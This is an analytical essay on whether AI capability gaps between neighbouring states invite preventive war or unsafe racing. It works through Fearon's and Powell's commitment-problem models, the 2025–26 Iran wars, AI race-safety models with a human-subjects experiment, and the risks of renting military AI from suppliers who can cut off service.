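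Such wars destroy lives and property, so some peaceful settlement would nearly always leave both states better off. A rising state that fears an attack could offer its neighbour generous terms for years to come. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that this offer may fail because of a commitment problem. Once the rising state is stronger, it will be able to demand better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. Its neighbour knows this in advance and discounts the promise.

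In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an invasion. This can happen even when the two governments agree exactly on who is stronger, understand each other's motives and both dislike war. Better intelligence or friendlier diplomacy would therefore not be enough to remove the problem.

### A worked example

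Suppose two neighbours dispute an offshore gas field that yields a benefit of 1 every year. Each values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit today, so the discount factor δ is 0.9 and all benefits from now on are worth V = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, but from next year its chance falls to p′. A war reduces its payoff by c, and the winner keeps the field for good.

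If the declining state attacks now, it can expect pV − c. If it waits, the most its neighbour can give it this year is the whole year's benefit, which is 1. Assume that from next year the rising state concedes only what its rival could win by war. That is p′V − c, which is worth δ times as much today. The declining state therefore attacks if

pV − c > 1 + δ(p′V − c)

With p = 0.7 and c = 1, attacking is worth 6 and waiting is worth 0.1 + 9p′. The state attacks if p′ is below about 0.656, so a fall in its chance of winning from 70 per cent to 65 per cent would be enough to make it attack.

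Higher war costs barely lower the threshold. Even if c is 5, half the value of everything in dispute, the threshold drops only to 0.611, because c appears on both sides of the comparison between striking and waiting. A state that waits will get terms based on what it could win in a later war, and that war would be costly too, so waiting saves it only the difference between bearing c now and bearing it a year later.

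The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rising state will bargain as hard as it can. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks instead what is the most a rising state could credibly promise. It will never settle for less than it could win by fighting, but it could give up everything beyond that. If war costs each side c, its neighbour would then receive p′V + c from next year rather than p′V − c. Applied to the gas field, the two assumptions give very different thresholds:

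| Cost of war to each state (c) | Attacks if p′ is below: rising state concedes as little as possible | Attacks if p′ is below: rising state concedes as much as it credibly can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.456 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.633 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.611 | never |

The destruction war causes deters a preventive attack mainly when the declining state expects to share in what peace preserves. In Powell's own version, war destroys a share d of the prize, and the declining state makes the offers. If both states are patient, the shift in the probability of winning must exceed d/(1 − d) to cause a war. That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the prize, and 25 if it destroys a fifth. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough.

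The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. In the earlier case, where the rising state concedes as little as possible and c = 1, there is no war if its neighbour's chance of winning falls evenly from 70 to 50 per cent over ten years, because the inequality does not hold in any year. If the same fall takes four years, the neighbour attacks at once. The critical drop in a single year is about 4.4 points at p = 0.7, compared with 6.7 for a state that starts with an even chance and 2.2 for one that starts at 90 per cent. A smaller drop is enough to tempt a dominant state because the rising state can hand over only one year's benefit immediately, and the dominant state could expect to get most of that anyway.

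Fearon doubts that this reasoning often causes a war on its own. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia press harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked. Yet at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. Their fear of Russia's growing power made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

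### Do AI gaps meet the conditions?

Most writing on preventive war and AI is about the United States and China and machines far more capable than today's. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash), for instance, considers AI that can match or exceed humans. Neighbours that compete over drones and targeting software are in a different position, but the same conditions apply to them.

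An expected shift in power must be fast to tempt a state to strike early, and military AI usually changes the odds slowly. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that rivals can keep up with programmes of their own if AI improves military power gradually, and that only a sudden leap would give one state a decisive advantage. The American experience with drones suggests that a military takes years to turn access to a technology into useful capability, which gives a neighbour time to respond. Some tactical changes are abrupt. For example, AI-assisted navigation sharply raises the share of drones that reach their targets. But this does not necessarily bring a similar jump in a state's chance of winning a war, and a neighbour can buy similar navigation modules.

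Leaders also have to see the shift coming, which is hard when the capability is software. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that assessments of AI capability are often wrong. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND analyst doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

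A declining state may still attack when it is unsure how much its position will worsen. In the gas-field example, suppose it doesn't know whether its chance of winning will stay at 70 per cent or drop to 50 per cent next year. It attacks if it thinks the drop is more than about 22 per cent likely, because it weighs the two outcomes by their likelihood. Uncertainty restrains it only if waiting will bring better information while there is still time to act. That seems plausible for a slow, visible programme of training and exercises, but less so for a secret software project.

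A hidden capability can also cause a war when neither side expects the gap to change. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about its recently reformed army than Russia did. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because Russian leaders had no reason to believe its claims and proving them would have meant revealing how Japan planned to win. A state with unusually good targeting software would face the same difficulty, since a demonstration might show its rival how to defeat it.

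An attack must also stop the neighbour's rise, or at least delay it for long enough. A real strike on a data centre or drone factory leaves behind engineers, trained crews and copies of the software, whereas in the model the winner takes everything. Rendall and colleagues suggest that eliminating a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. Data centres are now military targets, but when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, a war was already under way. A neighbour that rents its AI from a foreign company may have few facilities on its own territory to attack.

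Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, although they do not rule it out if one side faced a decisive disadvantage. Many regional rivals have no nuclear weapons, so this restraint would not protect them. There is most reason to worry where AI appears to give a large advantage to whoever attacks first, perhaps by finding an enemy's launchers and air defences within hours. Powell shows that such an advantage works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. In that model, war becomes unavoidable when a state's odds of winning if it attacks exceed its odds if the other side attacks by more than the same d/(1 − d).

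Competition can also lead to war without a change in the gap, because deterring a neighbour costs money every year. Powell argues that a state may prefer to fight if the long-run cost of deterrence exceeds the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat. In the gas-field example, spending an extra 0.3 a year on defence forever has a present value of 3, three times the assumed cost of a war. Two neighbours who keep matching each other's purchases could therefore make war more attractive even if neither gains on the other.

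### The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026

The wars involving Israel, the United States and Iran are the most obvious recent candidates for preventive wars in which AI mattered. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, saying it had to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The United States joined with limited strikes on nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again, on a much larger scale. According to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, this time they struck Iran's leadership, military installations and missile production sites as well as what was left of the nuclear programme.

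President Donald Trump's stated reasons for striking Iran had much in common with preventive reasoning. In a video released on the first day, Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that "could soon reach the American homeland" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In Reuters' *Trump says he ordered Iran strikes to thwart Tehran's nuclear, missile programs* (2026), he described the missile programme as growing rapidly. The same day, he called the strikes the "last, best chance" to hit Iran. The aims listed in AFP's *US President Trump lists 'clear' Iran war objectives as conflict spreads* (2026) included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and ensuring that it never obtained a nuclear weapon, but none concerned AI.

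Critics disputed the evidence. PolitiFact (2026) noted that the Defense Intelligence Agency had judged in May 2025 that Iranian missiles able to reach the United States were still years away. The Arms Control Association found no imminent threat and called the conflict a war of choice. These objections bear on whether the war was lawful and wise, but they do not rule out that it was preventive, since a preventive war is one that a state starts before the threat is imminent.

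The commitment problem could explain why diplomacy failed. Al-Monitor reported that Iran had signalled in talks that it was willing to stop stockpiling nuclear material. If American leaders thought that Iran was temporarily weak after the 2025 strikes and would break any deal once it recovered, even a good offer might not have satisfied them. But they may also have had aims that no nuclear deal could meet. Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their government, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that he had threatened in January to intervene if Iran kept killing protesters and had cited those deaths again after the strikes began. Fortune (2026) listed the many explanations the administration gave in the first week. With so many stated motives, it is difficult to say which was decisive.

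AI played a large part in how the United States fought, since its forces used Maven to process targets, but that does not make AI a reason for starting the war. An AI gap would have been a preventive cause only if American or Israeli leaders expected Iran to catch up in AI, or to gain something from it that would change the odds. There is no public evidence of this, such as an intelligence assessment of Iran's AI programme, a decision timed to some advance in it, or a campaign against Iranian computing centres and laboratories. Both attackers were well ahead of Iran in military AI, and a state that expects to keep its lead has no preventive reason to fight, since it can use the lead in negotiations year after year.

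AI could have contributed less directly. If commanders believed that targeting software would make the campaign shorter or more likely to succeed, that belief would have lowered c or raised p in their calculations. In the table, a lower c makes an attack more tempting. This is a reasonable guess about how a lead in AI might encourage a war that leaders already want for other reasons, but confirming it would require records of their deliberations.

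### Racing at the expense of safety

A lagging state that is too weak to attack may try to catch up by skipping precautions. It can shorten tests, field software that fails in unfamiliar conditions, or let a system strike without human approval. Competition may lead a government to accept risks it would otherwise refuse, although faster approval isn't reckless in itself.

The standard model of cutting corners on safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

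A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is known, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the runner-up stays behind, it expects a payoff of (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, that is, as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses safety of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

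With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe. Close races are the most dangerous, and in this version the leader cuts corners because a rival is right behind it. When each team knows only its own capability, safety rises in proportion to capability, so the lagging team takes the bigger risks.

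The model's most surprising result concerns information. For two teams, with μ = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when the teams know the least. If this carried over to neighbouring states, measuring the gap more accurately could make their competition more dangerous. But the teams in this model choose their level of safety only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time, and the risk of a common disaster grows as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high enough they can hold back in equilibrium,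 with the leader pausing while the follower catches up. Hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Neighbouring states watch each other for decades, so a model with repeated choices seems to fit them better than one with a single choice.

Reducing enmity always makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by having the winner give part of its gains to causes its competitors value. If the winner gives away half its gains, and the losers value those causes as much as winning, effective enmity halves. In the example with a lead of 0.2, safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

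Both race models describe a disaster that harms everyone, but a failure of military AI between neighbours would usually do less damage. A drone that misidentifies a vehicle may kill a state's own soldiers or the other side's civilians, and the competition continues afterwards. The competition also has no single prize or finishing line, so states have less incentive to gamble everything on winning. The models fit nuclear forces more closely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

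### An experiment on falling behind

There was little evidence that people behave this way until July 2026, when *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reported on a race between pairs of online participants. Its main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited.

Each participant played a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved it forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who won or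 tied could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. That risk rose in proportion to the share of its choices that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

These rules imply the following average earnings for a player who makes the same choice throughout, over the expected nine rounds:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
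|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

A player who always plays safe against a rival who never does gets the worst outcome at every level of risk. In a nine-round game, one unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

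Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Participants chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their appetite for risk, measured by a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose unsafe development significantly more often, 64 per cent of the time.

The finding about falling behind comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 per cent (a coefficient of −0.296 on being ahead, p = 0.048). For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, the chance of an unsafe choice would rise from 50 to about 57 per cent. The rival's last move had a stronger association with unsafe choices. If the rival had just been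 unsafe, the odds were about 84 per cent higher (p = 0.002), which would raise the same person's chance from 50 to 65 per cent.

The title overstates the first of these results. The effect of falling behind is no longer significant when the analysis excludes each participant's first choice (p = 0.113). For participants who had themselves been unsafe in the previous round, the summed coefficients have the opposite sign, meaning that those further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Most choices in the experiment were unsafe, so only a minority of rounds followed mutual safety. The response to a rival's unsafe move is much more robust, and it resembles neighbouring states matching each other's arms more than a lagging state acting out of desperation.

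Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything both players did before. Applying them to governments requires further assumptions. The participants were anonymous individuals playing for a few pounds in a task that took minutes. They knew the rival's exact position and the exact risk, neither of which a defence ministry would know about a neighbour's AI. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a military accident can kill other people and start a crisis. Ministries also have testing offices, lawyers and generals who may block a risky system, though political leaders can overrule them. The experiment also cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group whose members developed the same technology alone.

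## Buying capability by use instead of owning it

A lagging state that cannot wait for its own programme to mature can pay a supplier for the capability. In *pay-for-use purchasing*, the buyer pays by subscription, by task or by result, and the supplier keeps ownership or control. This may save the buyer years of development and training, but it lets the supplier affect whether the system works in a crisis. How much control the buyer gives up depends on who owns, operates and updates the system, and who can stop it.

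| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Who updates it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force package from another state | Usually the supplying state | The supplier's crews and planners, alongside local forces | Supplying state | Supplying government |
| Contractor-run defence service | Contractor | Contractor, under military supervision | Contractor | Contractor, its home government or the customer |
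| Subscription to a model or cloud service | Technology company | Customer's staff | Technology company | The company or its home government |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Customer holds its own copy | Customer's staff | Customer, or the developer by releasing a new version | No outsider, once the customer has the copy and the computers |

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. Downloading one is the main alternative to paying for use through a subscription.

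### Türkiye's force package for Azerbaijan

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought for 44 days in the autumn of 2020 over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region within Azerbaijan's recognised borders that ethnic Armenians had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan won back much of the land it had lost. Videos of strikes by Türkiye's TB2 drone made it famous, but Heiko Borchert, Torben Schütz and Joseph Verbovszky, writing in 2021 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argue that no weapon is decisive on its own. They highlight *war as a service*, in which one state supplies another state's forces with a complete package of equipment, operators, planning and training. Unlike hiring mercenaries, this is an arrangement between governments.

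Turkish support for Azerbaijan began before the war started on 27 September 2020. After Azerbaijan's border clashes with Armenia that July, Turkey and Azerbaijan held joint exercises. Reuters reported in October that monthly Turkish arms sales to Azerbaijan had risen from under $300,000 in July to $36 million in August and $77 million in September.

The package that RSIS describes included drones designed to work with Turkish missiles and jamming equipment. Turkish operation centres ran the drone missions and coordinated them closely with local troops. Turkish commanders planned operations, and advisers and engineers worked on the ground. The list covers what Türkiye offered in both Azerbaijan and Libya, so Azerbaijan may not have received all of it. Both governments denied at the time that Turkish forces took part in the fighting.

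Such a package directly addresses the organisational problem in Horowitz's theory. The receiving state borrows pilots and planners who have already done the work elsewhere. The TB2 is not primarily an AI system, but a lagging state would need the same kind of help to use decision-support software.

It is hard to say how much of Azerbaijan's victory was due to Türkiye. Azerbaijan had been modernising its forces for years and also flew Israeli drones, while Armenia, according to RSIS, had grossly neglected to adapt. Turkish help therefore reached a military that could already use it.

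The supplier also has to be willing to risk being drawn into the war and to let its partner take the credit. It needs a mature arms industry, because otherwise a third country can interrupt the service by withholding parts, as Canada did in October 2020 when it suspended exports to Türkiye of the camera the TB2 then used. A strong arms industry in the receiving country can also be an obstacle. Poland's order for 24 TB2s in 2021 drew complaints that Polish firms could have supplied something comparable.

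### Haftar's patrons in Libya

Türkiye had already helped change the course of a civil war in Libya. Khalifa Haftar, whose forces controlled the east of the country, attacked Tripoli in April 2019. He was still threatening the city when Türkiye increased its support for the UN-recognised government there. By June 2020 his forces had retreated from the capital.

Egypt and the United Arab Emirates backed Haftar's offensive, and he also brought in the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. But the Egyptian and Emirati governments drifted apart during the conflict, and his forces could not combine what each patron provided. RSIS calls the result a patchwork of loosely coordinated elements. The government in Tripoli, by contrast, received drones, jammers and planners from a single state that had designed them to work together.

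Two cases are not enough to show that one patron is better than several, and Türkiye also sent Syrian fighters, who may have mattered as much as the drones. Still, Haftar's experience suggests that a state needs some organisational capacity of its own even when it rents nearly everything else. It has to decide which patron's drones support which unit, and pass information between systems that were not designed to work together.

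### Private air defence in Ukraine

Companies can also run military services, an arrangement usually called defence-as-a-service by analogy with software that customers rent by the year. *‘Defence-as-a-Service’ is more than SaaS with guns*, a June 2026 Reuters Breakingviews column by Hay, gives the main argument for it. Drones and the defences against them change almost monthly, so a state that buys a fixed design for decades may end up with obsolete equipment. A service contract can instead require the supplier to keep the equipment up to date.

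Ukraine is trying this in wartime. A cabinet resolution of November 2025 lets companies form their own air defence groups to protect their sites from Russian drones, in an experiment that will run for at most two years. Some firms sell this protection to others. One of them, Carmine Sky, offers interceptor drones and automated turrets with heavy machine guns, according to *Private air defence takes off in Ukraine* (Voitenko, 2026). Only the air force chooses the targets and gives the order to fire.

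The companies pay for the weapons, ammunition, storage and training. Delo.ua's *Приватна ППО від 20 млн грн* (2026) puts the price of protecting a large industrial site at $250,000 to $500,000 or more, and says a serious site can cost from 20 million hryvnias (about $450,000). *Sky Sentinel Fundraiser Completed* (2026) reports that UNITED24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, raised $3.3 million for 22 Sky Sentinel turrets, or $150,000 each, so 20 million hryvnias would buy about three. Interceptor drones are far cheaper. Yuriy Myronenko, the scheme's main architect, says in AFP's *Ukraine lets firms deploy air defences against Russian attacks* (2026) that some cost less than $1,000.

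The number of companies in the scheme has grown much faster than the number defending anything:

| 2026 | Companies in the scheme | Companies with groups on duty | Targets destroyed since spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | 20 | 2 | Several |
| Mid-July | 51 | 4 | Over 50 |
| October | Nearly 100 | 6 | Over 60 |
| Mid-November | – | – | Nearly 90 |

The figures come from the defence ministry, as reported by Voitenko, Delo.ua, Dengi.ua's *Приватна ППО* (2026) and Ukrinform's *Приватна ППО знищила вже майже 90 повітряних цілей* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the figures because nobody publishes a register of the groups, their clients or their results.

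Nearly 90 targets is a small contribution. According to 24 Канал's *Понад 8000 знищених цілей* (2026), all Ukrainian forces together shot down more than 8,000 air targets in October, or about 260 a day. The private groups' total rose by up to 30 in the first half of November, their fastest pace so far but only about two a day. If each of the six companies spent 20 million hryvnias, the cost so far is roughly $30,000 per target, not counting wages. That figure will fall as the same equipment shoots down more targets. A factory owner may still find the price reasonable, since preventing one serious hit could repay it. The government estimates that Russian attacks cost Ukrainian businesses nearly $8 billion in 2026.

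The gap between signing up and going on duty has several causes. Ivan Stupak, a military analyst and former security service officer, told Dengi.ua that companies can realistically buy only jammers and a machine gun. Aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse said that sellers of lethal weapons require an end-user certificate, which states normally issue only to their own agencies. Companies have been able to borrow weapons from military units since March, but the army can take them back at any time. ZN.ua's *Приватна ППО для захисту підприємств* adds that employees may be called up, that companies may be liable for damage from falling debris, and that the scheme has no commercial model.

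Training seems to be less of an obstacle. Gvardiia, another provider, told Voitenko that a complete beginner can learn to fly an interceptor in about three weeks. The company recruits mainly from volunteer air defence units with combat experience, and a country at peace would not have such recruits.

Paying does not guarantee protection either. Stupak warned that commanders could move a company's group to defend bridges in Dnipro, for instance, and the company would have no claim. This benefits the Ukrainian state, because private money pays for defences that the air force can send where it needs them, but it also makes the scheme less attractive to the companies that fund it.

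### Contracts in Australia and Britain

The Australian and British contracts show how such services work in peacetime, though neither country faces a hostile neighbour across a land border. Australia hired the American company Anduril to protect a northern air force base from drones. Australian Defence Magazine's *Anduril to provide base protection services for RAAF Base Darwin* gives the price as A$30 million for three years. Anduril's Lattice software combines data from several kinds of sensor and links the sensors to equipment that can disable or destroy a drone. The company must keep improving the system throughout the contract.

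Janes (2025) reported that Anduril said it had delivered a detection system and trained the first users within 15 weeks of signing the contract, which is very fast for military equipment. But this is a trial. An air force spokesperson said in C-UAS Hub's *Anduril delivers UAS and intrusion detection system for RAAF* that it is meant to help the air force work out what it will need later. The contract does not yet show how well the system would perform against a determined attack.

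Renting a capability does not necessarily avoid the delays of ordinary procurement. Britain's Atlantic Net is meant to find submarines. The contractor will own and operate uncrewed vessels or sensors, AI will sort the acoustic data, and naval staff ashore will analyse what remains. In May 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence (2025) estimated the contract at £20 million before tax and expected it to start that September. But UK Ministry of Defence's *ATLANTIC NET* (2025), a notice published in October, announced that an invitation to tender would follow. The following spring, industry sources told Janes (2026) that five consortia were still competing, out of 26 proposals that had met the requirements.

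In the British case, companies also took most of the early financial risk. General Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, said in a speech that industry had invested four pounds for every pound of public money, and that the demonstrators drew on about £500 million of research and development (Willett, 2025, *UK takes further programme steps on ‘Atlantic Bastion’ ASW concept*). A £20 million contract cannot repay that, so the companies presumably expect much larger orders later. A small state with a single base to protect could not offer orders that large, and might have to pay more or accept a system designed for someone else.

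Ostatník, in *Billion-dollar question*, recommends renting for surveillance, cargo delivery and training, where the same aircraft flies repeatedly. Renting does not suit attack drones that are destroyed in use, and a state needs large stocks of them before a war starts. This limits how far pay-for-use can change a regional balance, because a state that rents surveillance may find targets it has no weapons to hit.

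### What models cost to rent and to run

A subscription to a general-purpose AI model can be very cheap relative to its military value. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that the American military's use of AI in the war against Iran peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, equal to the use of 80,000 heavy civilian users. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000 a day, about the price of one Switchblade attack drone. At $25 per million, it would cost $500,000 a day.

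The possible savings in staff are larger. According to Späth, a 20-person cell using Maven in tests matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell that the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A small state that could never train 2,000 targeting officers might be able to train 20. It would still need the satellites, drones and databases that supply Maven with information, which account for much of the cost.

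Costs rise quickly when AI agents work for hours without supervision. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, 500 defence analysts working 250 days a year would use $300 million of AI annually. Cheaper models can reduce the bill. The testing company Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on its index of general ability, against 44 for the larger Muse Wonder, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task.

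An open-weight model has no subscription fee, but someone has to buy and run the computers. Suppose a suitable server costs $400,000, lasts four years and needs $50,000 a year for power and maintenance. It then costs $150,000 a year. At a subscription price of $5 per million tokens, the same money would buy about 82 million tokens a day, enough for some 330 heavy users by the measure Späth uses. On these invented figures, a ministry would save money by running its own server only if it had more heavy users than that and the server could handle the load.

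As an option between buying by use and owning, a ministry can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. If the company withdraws, the ministry can move the same model to another host or to its own machines. Its staff would not have to learn a new system, as they would if a closed model disappeared.

### Does a short lag let smaller states keep up?

Späth argues that open models keep closing the gap with the best closed ones within months, and calls this a "rubber-band" effect. On this view, the United States and China are in a real race for the best model, while other states can obtain AI that is good enough for their purposes without developing it. No state other than these two can control every layer of the technology, from chips to software, so the rest must choose whom to depend on and on what terms, which Späth calls managed dependency.

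Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. That difference matters to a state whose allies object to Chinese software.

Three months is short compared with the time an army needs to change its habits. Suppose the leading state rents the best closed model and takes 12 months to make it part of routine work. The lagging state downloads an equivalent model three months later but takes 30 months to adopt it. It finishes 21 months behind, and only three of those months come from getting the model later. Späth's claim is right about access, but slower adoption will often account for more of the gap.

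The lag could matter more in computer security. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in that field. An attacker with the better model could search a neighbour's networks for half a year before the neighbour's own tools could find the same weaknesses. General test scores may also be misleading for work such as recognising camouflaged vehicles, where performance depends on images that no public model was trained on.

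The rubber-band effect may not last. Späth expects a growing contest between companies trying to protect their best models and rivals trying to copy them at lower cost. If developers stopped releasing open models, a state could keep using the copies it had, but a copy three months behind today would be 15 months behind in a year, assuming closed models kept improving at the same pace. The state would still need imported processors, which other governments can refuse to sell.

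### When a supplier stops the service

In 2022, Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones that relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk refused a request to activate the service there, as Hay recalls, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off working coverage, then corrected this because the coverage had never been on. The refusal still shaped the operation, since Ukraine depended on Starlink across the front and had no comparable alternative.

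A customer that can switch suppliers is less vulnerable to a cut-off. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft concluded that this broke its terms of service, and in September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services the unit used. But according to The Guardian, the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first report, and intelligence sources told the paper that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The unit probably lost little capability, though switching took some effort.

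A supplier's home government can also cut off access, even when the supplier wants to continue. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. That October, Lawfare's analysis of the episode described the American system as licensing in practice, although the government says it does not require licences. Customers could lose access because of a dispute they had no part in. Those who had designed their software to work with several companies' models could switch, perhaps to a somewhat weaker one.

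A 19-day interruption means the service was available for about 95 per cent of the year, but that average is misleading for a military user because a neighbour may choose to attack during those 19 days. The supplier may also be most likely to refuse service in a crisis, when it fears being drawn into a war.

A simple example shows what the buyer is gambling on. Suppose a lagging state has a 40 per cent chance of repelling an attack with its own forces, and 50 per cent with a rented targeting service. If it rents and the service stops, its chance falls to 30 per cent, because its staff have lost the habit of working without it. With q as the probability that the service works when needed, renting improves its chances if

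50q + 30(1 − q) > 40

so q must be above one half. Now suppose the state keeps an open-weight model and a trained team in reserve, so that losing the service leaves it at 38 per cent. Renting then pays if q is above about 17 per cent. The reserve costs money in every year that nothing goes wrong, and a finance ministry will be tempted to cut it.

An expected cut-off can also create the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war attractive. A state that hears its supplier will not renew the contract could be tempted to attack before the service ends, like the declining state in the gas-field example. No war is known to have started for this reason, but a supplier that wants to avoid one would do better to phase out the service slowly than to announce a cut-off date.

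### When renting narrows a gap and when it widens it

Türkiye's packages had opposite effects on the balance in Libya and in the Caucasus. They rescued the side under siege in Tripoli, but in the Caucasus they strengthened Azerbaijan, which was already richer than Armenia and modernising faster. Armenia had no comparable support. An assessment of any rental arrangement should therefore start with whom the supplier will serve. If the supplier will deal only with the leading state, the gap widens, even if the service is cheap.

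If both neighbours can pay for AI by use, the smaller one tends to benefit more at first. Building a targeting system or training a model costs about the same whether a state uses it ten times or ten thousand times, so a small army that owns one pays far more per use. A fee per task removes most of that disadvantage. Contracts that include operators and training help further, since lagging states often lack both. The leading state may respond by increasing its own effort, and total effort would then rise even as the gap narrows.

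The leading state can regain its advantage once both states have access to rented models. It probably has better data to feed into them, more people to use the results and more weapons to act on them. It can also afford more computing time in a crisis.

Buyers also need enough expertise to know what they are renting. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), conclude that procurement authorities need clear lines of responsibility for decisions and their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. The states with the most reason to rent often have the fewest people who could run such tests. A lagging state might rent a detection system that works well in the supplier's demonstrations but fails against its neighbour's drones.

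Governments have so far been cautious about renting their most important capabilities. Hay notes that service contracts make up less than 5 per cent of the $71 billion in American military space spending planned for 2027, and suggests that states may fear losing a critical function or seeing its price rise. A poor state may have to accept these risks because it has no equivalent system of its own.

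### Two neighbours with one supplier

When two rivals rent the same model or service, updates reach both at once and neither has an advantage in the technology itself. Each can test the software its neighbour uses, which removes some of the uncertainty about a capability that satellites cannot observe. In Richardson's terms, each state may then react less to the other's software and more to differences in training and weapons, which are easier to observe.

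Neighbouring states that use the same model also share its faults. If the model tends to mistake a certain kind of military exercise for preparations to attack, both headquarters may receive the same false warning about each other at the same time. Officers on each side might then take the other side's reaction as confirmation. Different models would be less likely to make identical errors, although models trained on similar data may still fail in similar ways.

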